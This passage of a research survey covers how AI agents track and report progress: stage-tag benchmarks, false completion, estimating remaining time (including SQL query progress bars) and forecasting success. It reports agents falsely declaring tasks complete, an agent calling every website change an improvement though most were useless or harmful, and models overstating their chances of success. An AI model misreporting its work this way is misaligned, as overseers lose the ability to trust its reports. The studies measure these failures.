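| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

gpt-6-astra initially scored zero throughout because of a formatting problem. It enclosed every reply in a structured data format, and the scoring program could not read its tags until Wang and colleagues removed this wrapper. gpt-5.6-sol enclosed about a third of its replies in the same way.

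Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong mid-task tags were for a stage that was already over. Most of the rest marked the task as complete too early. The errors were also persistent. In 67 per cent of gpt-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong.

The tag definitions may explain some of these errors. An agent that has fixed one fault and is asking about the next has changed something but is still gathering information, so two tags seem to fit. The runs with no correct mid-task report were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which is consistent with this explanation. But gpt-6-astra chose the intended tag every time, so the instructions were clear enough for at least one model. Wang and colleagues caution that the errors do not show that a model's internal record of the task was out of date.

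gpt-6-astra's errors after completion have a plausible explanation too. All of them named an earlier stage. Some tasks ended correctly when the agent transferred the customer to a human, and gpt-6-astra did not report completion at any of the 18 points after such a transfer. Nor did it do so at 42 other points where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved. It may have been waiting for confirmation, while the benchmark counted the task as complete as soon as the environment met its conditions. Wang and colleagues identified confirmation only by searching for words such as "fixed" and "thanks", and they don't claim that caution caused the pattern.

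A model can report its progress incorrectly and still complete the task. In one run, gpt-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

### Wrong stages and missing reports

An agent may misjudge its stage or fail to report it at all. To separate these failures, Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each script stops at five points. The model should report its stage at four of them and act without reporting at the fifth.

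One script asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the agent has moved the meeting, it should tell the user what comes next and attach the tag for an unfinished task. It could fail by:

- sending the notifications without replying first
- replying without a tag
- writing a tag that the software cannot read
- writing the tag for the wrong stage

Six of the seven models in the main test were again much more accurate once the task was finished, scoring between 29 and 89 points above their average for the earlier stages. The seventh, gpt-5.5, had no clear gap. The most extreme model, qwen3.5-35b-a3b, gave a correct report 97.9 per cent of the time at the end but only 2.9 per cent after the first of two steps.

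The errors differed from those in τ²-bench. Wrong tags accounted for no more than 13.6 per cent of outcomes at any stage, and less than 2 per cent at most stages. Missing reports and premature actions were more common. When Wang and colleagues told the models the correct stage, the gap barely narrowed, so stage recognition was not the main problem in these scripts.

Acting without reporting a stage is also a less clear fault than reporting the wrong one. The instructions required a tag only on written replies, so a model that went straight to the next action had skipped the expected reply rather than mislabelled its progress. When Wang and colleagues excluded these cases, the gap almost disappeared for two models but remained large for others.

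When the model had left out the tag, Wang and colleagues asked it directly about the stage, and it answered correctly 98 per cent of the time. But this was an easy test, because the correct answer was always NEEDS_INFO. In separate cases where models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers asked again 820 times, and the models repeated the error every time.

A missing report can end a run that is going well. In another trial, Wang and colleagues ended a run whenever the model omitted the tag or reported completion. Missing tags ended 22.7 per cent of runs, and false reports of completion ended 1.6 per cent. The agents completed 40.8 per cent of tasks under this rule, compared with 53.8 per cent when the software instead stopped at a reply with no action. The instructions also differed, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

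### False completion

False completion means signalling that a task is finished when its goal has not been met. In one τ²-bench run, the customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the software stopped.

Wang and colleagues tested whether they could cause false completion without changing how much work remained. When the agent in each script had finished one step and another was pending, they removed the tool it needed for the second step and added a note saying that another system would handle that step. In the meeting example, the participants would still not have received their notifications. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, with an increase in every model.

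This shows that the reports depended on more than the state of the task, but it doesn't show why. The models may have taken COMPLETED to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would have been true. Wang and colleagues also changed two things at once, so the rise measures the combined effect of both changes.

In a follow-up with eight models, Wang and colleagues varied the tool and the responsibility separately. Each change increased false completion. Removing the tool also made the models report more often, and some of the extra reports were correct. They limit their conclusions to behaviour and say that none of their tests identifies a mechanism inside the models. In the main scripts, the stage, the length of the conversation and the available actions all changed together, so the mid-task decline could have more than one cause. They recommend checking a model's progress reports against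 an independent record of the task, where one exists.

### Reaching the goal and failing to stop

An agent can also finish a task without recognising that it has finished. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that turns on a lamp as instructed and then keeps moving around the house. Most benchmarks would record this as a failure, just as if the agent had never found the lamp.

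Chen and colleagues separated these cases in a test called VIGIL, which has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees only the view in front of it and isn't told whether its actions have worked. It must end each task with a report, such as "success" or "open", and the test compares that report with the actual state of the house. Each model gets one score for ending with the goal met, and another for both meeting the goal and reporting it correctly.

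Two models met the goal in a similar share of tasks but differed widely in how often they correctly reported it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 ended with the goal met in 40.4 per cent of tasks, and correctly reported this in 37.1 per cent of all tasks. For InternVL3.5-38B the figures were 39.9 and 17.4 per cent. Doubao correctly reported about nine in ten of its successes, and InternVL fewer than half. InternVL often ran out of steps without making a report.

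The gap between the two scores does not measure false reports of success, because an agent that announces success immediately, with the goal unmet, scores zero on both. Chen and colleagues therefore counted these reports separately and found them prominent among the failures of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Telling the agents whether their actions had worked helped them reach the goal more often, but it improved final reports only in models whose reports already tracked the state of the task. An agent may get feedback that it pressed a switch successfully and still fail to conclude that the task is over.

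Continuing to work after a task has succeeded can waste time and even undo the work. Language-model agents often check and repair their own plans repeatedly. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when both the checks and the repairs are unreliable, a repair can damage a plan that was already correct.

### Mistaking stagnation for progress

Some tasks have no natural finish, so the agent has to judge whether each change is an improvement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as text length, page size and the number of steps. The agent could not see the simulator or its formula.

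In one run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a customer quotation and made two other changes that web designers often recommend, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent described all six changes as improvements.

It did the same in all 54 rounds of the experiment, although 56 per cent of the changes brought no gain or made things worse. Because the claim never varied, no one could use it to tell good changes from bad ones.

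Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six rounds for each:

| Basis for keeping a change | Harmful or useless changes kept | Useful changes rejected | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the website and the changes | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

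The zeros in the last row follow from the design, since the simulator's count also defined which changes were useful. The stronger model's result is more informative. The model had the full text of the website and was told to be critical, but it still made errors in both directions, because nothing it read showed how visitors would respond.

Park and Choi then tried a task with visible requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now made no errors. When the decision rested on the agent's own claim, half of the changes were still unproductive, because nothing checked the requirements. This supports their view that the evaluator's access to evidence matters as well as its ability.

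This small pilot used one agent model and simulated visitors, and Park and Choi do not claim that the order of the final scores would hold in a larger test. The simulator's count is also a narrow measure of success. It rose when the agent removed email verification, but the stronger model rejected that change because the extra sign-ups would be unverified. Whether the change was progress depends on whether the website's owner wants more sign-ups or more genuine users.

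## Estimating the time and work that remain

A system that has correctly recognised its stage still has to work out how much is left. R²VLM's progress figure, for example, can be exactly right and still give no idea whether the remaining steps will take a minute or a day. The usual rule for turning such a fraction into a time is:

Remaining time = elapsed time × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the fraction of the task done so far. The rule assumes that the rest will go at the same average pace as the finished part. If the first quarter of a task took 20 minutes, the whole task should take 80, which leaves 60.

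### When the last step is the longest

Suppose a task has ten subtasks. Nine take an hour each and the last takes nine hours, so the whole task takes 18. A progress bar that counts finished subtasks gives these figures:

| Hours elapsed | Progress bar | Predicted time left | Actual time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 7 h | 15 h |
| 6 | 60% | 4 h | 12 h |
| 9 | 90% | 1 h | 9 h |
| 12 | 90% | 1 h 20 min | 6 h |
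| 15 | 90% | 1 h 40 min | 3 h |
| 17 | 90% | 1 h 53 min | 1 h |

After nine hours, the bar shows 90 per cent and the rule predicts one more hour, but half the work remains. During the last subtask, the predicted time left grows while the actual time left shrinks. The two are briefly equal after about 16 hours, by coincidence.

The bar's count of finished subtasks is correct throughout. The error is in the total, which the rule sets at ten hours. With the right total, p after nine hours would be 9/18, and the rule would correctly predict nine more hours. Closer monitoring of the first nine subtasks would not reveal the error. The hospital robot that had learned its travel times at night had the same problem.

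### Why no estimator works for every program

A cleverer estimator might examine the task itself to find the total. For computer programs, a short proof shows that no method can always do this. Suppose someone had a procedure that could examine any program and always answered with a number of steps. If the program was going to stop eventually, the number would be at least as large as the number of steps it had left. If the program was going to run forever, the number could be anything. That person could then do the following:

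1. Take any program and get the procedure's number, N.
2. Run the program for N steps.
3. If it stops, it is a program that halts.
4. If it is still running, it will never stop, because a program that was going to stop would have done so by now.

If a procedure could take any program and calculate a time by which it will finish, if it ever does, then running the program for that long would show whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. So no procedure can calculate such a time limit for every program.

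It matters that the procedure always gives an answer, because running a program to the end and counting its steps gives one only when it is no longer needed, and some programs never end. Strictly, the proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, which limits how long a program can run before it finishes or starts repeating itself, but 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

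The proof rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it still allows good estimates on familiar tasks. A programmer can see that a loop which adds up 1,000 numbers will run 1,000 times. Estimates that are usually close but sometimes wrong are also possible, because the proof concerns guaranteed bounds. Designers can also impose a bound, such as a one-hour limit on an agent, but they must still forecast separately whether the agent will succeed in that time.

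### Progress bars for database queries

Database queries are among the best-studied practical cases. A large query can run for hours, and an administrator may have to decide whether to stop it. Two groups independently published the first progress indicators for queries in 2004. *Estimating Progress of Execution for SQL Queries*, by Chaudhuri, Narasayya and Ramamurthy, describes one that was tested in Microsoft SQL Server. A group at the University of Wisconsin developed the other.

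A database carries out a query through a set of operators. One reads a table, another discards the rows that don't match, and another looks up related rows in a second table. Each operator requests rows one at a time from the operator below it. The Microsoft method counts these requests:

Progress = requests made so far / total requests the query will make

*Operator and Query Progress Estimation in Microsoft SQL Server Live Query Statistics* (Lee, König and colleagues, 2016) explains that the software can measure the first number precisely with almost no overhead. The second depends on a prediction of how many rows each operator will produce. These predictions are often wrong, which is the same difficulty as in the ten-subtask problem.

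Many database queries begin by reading a table whose size is already known, so the estimator can estimate progress from the share of that table read so far. This works well if every row takes about the same amount of work. It also works if the rows come in random order, because the rows already read are then a fair sample of the rest.

Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy (2005) showed in *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?* that such estimators can guarantee almost nothing in the worst case. Their argument uses a query like this one. The database goes through a list of 1,000 customers and, for each one who meets some condition, looks up that customer's orders in a table of 10,000. Only the 901st customer meets the condition, and that customer's account code is either x, which has no orders, or y, which has 9,009. The query takes 1,001 requests if the code is x and 10,010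 if it is y.

After 900 customers, the query is either 90 per cent or 9 per cent done. The database keeps only summary statistics about each table, and one changed value need not alter them. The estimator therefore has the same information in both cases and must give the same figure. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that no estimator of this kind can be guaranteed to tell even whether a query is more or less than half done, however wide a margin it is allowed around the halfway point. They add that such data occur in practice, for example when a few values account for most of the rows in a large table.

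They compared three estimators, which differ in what they assume about the rows still to come. Applied to the customer example, with the two possible totals as the bounds, they give:

| Estimator | Assumption | Estimate after 900 customers | If the query is 90% done | If it is 9% done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of input read | The remaining rows resemble the earlier ones | 90% | Correct | 10 times too high |
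| "pmax" | The query will do the least work still possible | 90% | Correct | 10 times too high |
| "safe" | Either extreme may happen | 28% | 3.2 times too low | 3.2 times too high |

The "safe" estimator divides the requests made so far by √(1,001 × 10,010), or about 3,165, which is the same factor away from both totals. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case. But its estimates are worse in easy cases. On one query where the share of input read was almost exactly right as a measure of progress, "safe" was still off by 20 per cent at the end.

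Easy cases were common. The "pmax" estimator never underestimates progress, and it overestimates by a factor of at most the average number of requests per input row. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that this average ranged from 1.001 to 2.782 on 21 queries from a standard business benchmark, and never exceeded 1.79 on seven long-running queries of an astronomy database. But they also proved that no estimator can reliably detect which kind of data it has while a query is running.

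The method a database uses also affects how predictable its remaining work is. In one experiment, the row that caused the most work came last. The largest error of "pmax" was 49.5 percentage points when the database looked up matches row by row, but only 19.2 points when it read both tables in full, because the known table sizes limit how much work can remain. A designer who needs good estimates can sometimes choose a method whose work is predictable, even if another method might be faster.

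### From work to minutes

These guarantees concern the amount of work, and equal amounts of work can take very different amounts of time. In *GSLPI*, Li, Nehme and Naughton built both 2004 indicators into the same database system and found the same error in each. Both estimated the remaining time as if the rest of the query would run at its current speed.

One test query had two stages. The first read rows from disk and handled about 6.7 million requests every ten seconds. The second had 15 million requests but took only about three seconds because its rows were already in memory. During the first stage, the old method applied the disk speed to the second stage and predicted that it would take 22.4 seconds. On some benchmark queries, the predicted remaining time was 30 times the actual time.

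Li and colleagues instead calculated a separate speed for each stage from the database's estimates of how much processing and disk access the stage would need. Their method predicted 3.75 seconds for the second stage. The average error exceeded 5 percentage points on only three of the benchmark's 22 queries. But they ran one query at a time on a machine with no other work, and competition from other jobs would make speeds harder to predict.

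An estimator can also revise its totals as it goes. If an operator has produced 2,000 rows from the first quarter of its input, SQL Server 2016 projects 8,000 in all. The projection is still wrong when the early rows are unrepresentative. Lee and colleagues show a query in which two operators quickly reached 99 per cent, then stayed there for a long time. They point out that an administrator can learn from the stalled figure that the predicted total was wrong and where to look.

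### Language models' estimates of their own time

A language model has less information than a database for estimating how long its work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model can learn from its training text how long tasks take people, and its prompt may include the current time. But it normally receives no running clock and no measurement of its own speed. It might write 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of code in 4 seconds on one computer and 20 seconds on another, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases.

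Garikaparthi ran four experiments with GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

In the first experiment, each model estimated how many seconds it would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a document, and then did the task. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both gave somewhat longer estimates for tasks that took longer. The small models' median estimates were too short, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times.

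GPT-5's estimates looked better when it reasoned more. At the highest reasoning setting, its median overestimate fell to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning making the tasks take longer, which brought the actual times closer to the estimates.

The second experiment asked which of two tasks would take longer. On randomly chosen pairs the models were nearly always right. Garikaparthi considered these pairs too easy, since the durations often differed by a factor of two to four, and selected 26 harder ones. On these the models were right 46 to 58 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In 11 of the harder pairs, the task labelled as harder was meant to be quicker, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 relies on how hard a task sounds. That is plausible, but the score could also be chance. A model guessing at random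 would get two or fewer right about 3 per cent of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about 12 per cent of the time. For scheduling, the result on random pairs may matter more, because putting two tasks in the wrong order wastes little time when they take nearly equally long.

In the third experiment, the models estimated a task's duration after finishing it. GPT-4o's typical answer was 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19.

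The fourth gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer tasks that required tools:

| Task | GPT-5: actual time | Estimate ÷ actual | GPT-4o: actual time | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a web page | 53 s | 6.8 | 8 s | 11 |
| Debug a project | 44 s | 9.5 | 12 s | 15 |
| Analyse data | 41 s | 5.9 | 616 s | 0.4 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0 | 615 s | 0.8 |
| Reorganise old code | 67 s | 7.1 | 609 s | 0.5 |
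| Write a set of tests | 57 s | 26 | 611 s | 2.0 |

Garikaparthi summarises the estimates as 5 to 10 times off. That is true for five of GPT-5's six tasks but none of GPT-4o's. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted almost exactly the same time, which suggests that a time limit ended them, although Garikaparthi does not say so. If so, the ratios for those runs are little evidence of how well GPT-4o predicts the length of a task it finishes. The estimates GPT-4o made afterwards were much worse, at no more than a twentieth of the actual time.

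All of these figures come from asking the models, so they don't show whether the models' internal activations contain better signals of how far their reasoning has progressed.

### People are late too

People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even with a clock and a calendar. This tendency is called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students how long they would need to finish their theses.

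| | Average |
|---|---|
| Estimate if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days |
| Estimate if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days |
| Actual time | 55.5 days |

Buehler and colleagues found that the average student took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate, and only about 30 per cent finished in the time they had predicted. People underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When predicting their own times, they concentrated on their plan for the work and neglected how long similar work had taken before. They also tended to explain past delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant.

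The students' average time was 1.6 times their average estimate, a smaller error than GPT-5's factor of six. The comparison is loose, because the students were predicting weeks of work and GPT-5 was predicting seconds. The students also underestimated, while GPT-5 overestimated. An underestimate leaves a colleague waiting, as a late flight might have left Joe's colleague. An overestimate might lead the colleague to make other arrangements unnecessarily.

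### What a clock or a log would fix

A clock would eliminate the errors in the third experiment, because the software that runs an agent can record when a task starts and ends and calculate the duration without asking the model. A clock also supplies the elapsed time in the extrapolation rule, but not the total, which the students' calendars didn't supply either.

When a new task resembles old ones, a machine can estimate the total time from a log of past durations. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the same method, which Kahneman and Lovallo proposed for human planners. The planner collects similar past projects, finds how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. The estimate is then based on how long such projects usually take rather than on how the plan should unfold.

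A log of estimates and outcomes could also help correct a steady bias. Dividing GPT-5's six estimates for the longer tasks by 6.1, its median error in the first experiment, would bring five of them within a factor of 1.6 of the actual time. The sixth, for the set of tests, would still be more than four times too long. The same correction for GPT-4o, dividing by 3.6, would improve the estimates for its two short runs but worsen those for three of its four long runs. These are calculations after the fact on a dozen runs, but they show that a correction factor helps only while the error stays the same.

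Garikaparthi tested a simple version of such feedback. GPT-5 estimated and carried out five tasks, learned how far off it had been on one of them, and then estimated five new tasks. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the new tasks may have been easier to estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi recommends external clocks and logs of actual durations for scheduling, but did not test either.

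Research on databases provides better evidence that past runs help. In *A Statistical Approach Towards Robust Progress Estimation*, König, Ding and colleagues (2012) compared three leading estimators and found that each did badly on many queries, with at least five times the error of the best estimator for the same query. They then trained a model on past queries to predict each estimator's error on a new one, and used the estimator with the lowest predicted error. This substantially reduced the errors, even on queries very different from those in the training data. The proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues still applies, because a new query can contain a row that takes a lot of work and is unlike anything in past queries.

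The log has no entry for a step that nobody has done before, but a clock can still show that the step is taking longer than predicted. In the ten-subtask example, the first nine subtasks took an hour each and the last took nine hours. Two hours into the last one, the operator could already tell that the prediction of one hour was wrong.

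## Forecasting whether the attempt will succeed

A task that is running late may still succeed, and a task that is on schedule may be certain to fail. A success forecast is therefore a separate judgement from an estimate of the remaining time. In symbols it is:

Success forecast = P(Y = 1 | h)

Y is 1 if the current attempt reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The history h contains all the information the agent has: its instructions, its actions so far and their results.

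The probability that an attempt will succeed can be far from the chance that the next step is correct. Suppose an agent must take 50 steps, each has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, and any error ruins the attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance of success at the start is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. An agent that reported 98 per cent at every step would be right about the steps but badly overconfident about the task. The chance of success can also be higher than the chance that the next step is correct, because some errors can be fixed. A programmer who opens the wrong file loses a minute and can still fix the bug. An attempt can also fail even if every step is correct, as when a hospital robot takes every turning correctly on its way to a courier who has already left.

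The outcome of a whole attempt is also easier to check than individual steps. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that many paths can lead to the same goal, so there is often no single correct next step.

### Forecasts before the work starts

An agent that could predict failure before starting could decline the task or ask for help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The forecasting prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The same models attempted the problems in a separate conversation.

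Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the problems better than chance. Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models within each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in capability and AUROC tended to rise. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

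For this experiment, Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the hidden reasoning that some models do before they reply. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole problem while working out its forecast.

A second experiment tested whether models could use their forecasts to make decisions. Each model received a series of nine contracts, one at a time. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. On average, half of the contracts were for problems the model could solve. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its failures. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such series for each model.

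Because the odds were even, a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and so would one that accepted half of them at random. To make a profit, a model had to accept a larger share of the contracts it could fulfil than of those it couldn't. For example, if it accepted 70 per cent of the contracts it could fulfil and 30 per cent of those it couldn't, it would earn 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = $0.20 per contract offered. A model with perfect foresight would earn $0.50.

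Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even throughout. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, even though their AUROC improved only slightly. They already had some ability to rank the problems, and began to benefit from it once they became more cautious. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50 per cent, even after repeated failures.

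The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their forecasts. Each model tended to accept a contract when its forecast was above a certain threshold, and the thresholds implied that the models were averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the poor decisions came from inflated forecasts rather than from poor reasoning about them. They also take the consistency as some evidence that the stated forecasts reflect what guides the models' behaviour. But each model gave its forecast just before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the forecast.

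The experiment also didn't require much self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore rank the problems by how hard they are for language models in general.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found similarly generic knowledge when models predicted how they would behave in tests of tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The most advanced models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than small models were, and their predictions matched the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. The study did not test predictions of success at long tasks, but its results suggest one reason why a more capable model need not be a better judge of its own chances.

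### Forecasts while the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it learned more about its task. They gave ten models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two) 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

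Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete. It later fell below its starting point, as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first action. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

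*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made before, during and after work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. One agent did the programming, and a second agent running on the same model made the forecasts. The forecasting agent could read the project's files but not run the tests. Before the work, it saw only the task and the original project. During the work, it saw the programming agent's record so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).

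| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work (AUROC) | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
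| After the work, when asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The percentages in the second and last rows come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate, so they may be off by a point.

Average forecasts fell during the work in all three models. They fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the drop probably does not reflect growing awareness of trouble. The averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. When every forecast drops by the same amount, overconfidence shrinks but the ranking of attempts stays the same. GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence, for example, fell from 32 points to 12 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC remained at 0.53.

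Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that succeeded, compared with 38 points in attempts that failed. The relationship was weak, but a supervisor who stopped the attempts with the steepest falls would have stopped a slightly disproportionate share of the successful ones. Gemini 3 Pro is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it succeeded at only 22 tasks, so this estimate is imprecise.

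Kaddour and colleagues don't establish why the forecasts fell. Perhaps unfinished work looks unconvincing whether or not it will succeed. That would also fit the recovery in all three models' forecasts once the patch was complete.

Their results differ from those of Barkan and colleagues, who found that the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The two groups used different models and tasks, and in the earlier experiment the agent judged its own work as it went along. A change in average confidence was not a reliable sign of failure in either case.

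*Last Step Matters* (2026) examines agents that gather information over many steps and often switch from one line of search to another. Their stated confidence predicted success much better after the final switch. This is of limited use for early warning, because no one knows during a task whether the latest switch will be the last.

### Why the finished patch did not help

In all three models, the forecasting agent's AUROC was lower after the work was complete than before it began, even though the agent had the most information at the end. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it could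 not look up. It raised its forecast to 82 per cent after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. With 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide:

| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

All three models differed in the same direction, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The overconfidence itself is much clearer, since the average forecasts after the work were 34 to 55 points too high.

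Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's forecasts were 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, while Gemini's forecasts were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the forecasting agent to look for bugs before giving its forecast, rather than just asking it whether the patch was correct. One patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. Under the original instructions, the agent judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25 per cent. The patch failed. But on another task, where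 the patch also failed, looking for bugs lowered the forecast only from 92 to 85 per cent.

Across the 100 tasks, the new instructions reduced overconfidence by about 14 points on average and more than doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52. To find out whether the reviewers had become more perceptive or merely more pessimistic, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in forecasts for good and bad patches:

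| | Drop for patches that worked | Drop for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its forecasts for good and bad patches alike. Anyone with a record of past results could have made that correction without a second review. A standard statistical adjustment of the original forecasts reduced GPT's expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones, which would be an improvement in judgement, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

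The bug-finding reviewers still did worse than a simple forecaster who gave every task the model's overall success rate, p. That forecaster would get a Brier score (lower is better) of p(1 − p), which is 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The reviewers scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The simple forecaster has the advantage of knowing the success rate in advance but, like Forecaster A, cannot rank the patches.

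Even when all three models agreed, they were usually wrong. Before starting work, they made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

### Newer models

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested date from late 2025. *AgentTime* (2026) includes results for newer models on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. These models predicted their own scores on the tests, which is not strictly the same as forecasting success.

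Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions correlated only weakly with their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually predicted scores more than 10 points too low.

So not all recent models are overconfident. But a model that usually underestimates its performance can still miss how badly it has failed. On one task involving the source code of the programming language PHP, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both recognised that the work had gone badly, but still predicted scores of around 70 per cent. The actual scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent.

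### Training on eventual outcomes

All of these forecasts came from models with no special training in forecasting. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better ones. The model acted as an agent in three text-based environments: ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks; TextWorld, a set of text adventure games; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each step it chose an action and wrote a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of eventually succeeding.

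Earlier methods had rewarded a model for correctly judging its current answer or step. Hathidara waited until the attempt had ended and compared every forecast along the way with the final outcome. The reward for each forecast was:

Reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y is the outcome. This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. It encourages honest forecasts, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the true chance of success is p. With probability p the attempt succeeds and the squared error is (1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it fails and the squared error is c². The average reward is therefore:

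1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

= 1 − p + 2pc − c²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

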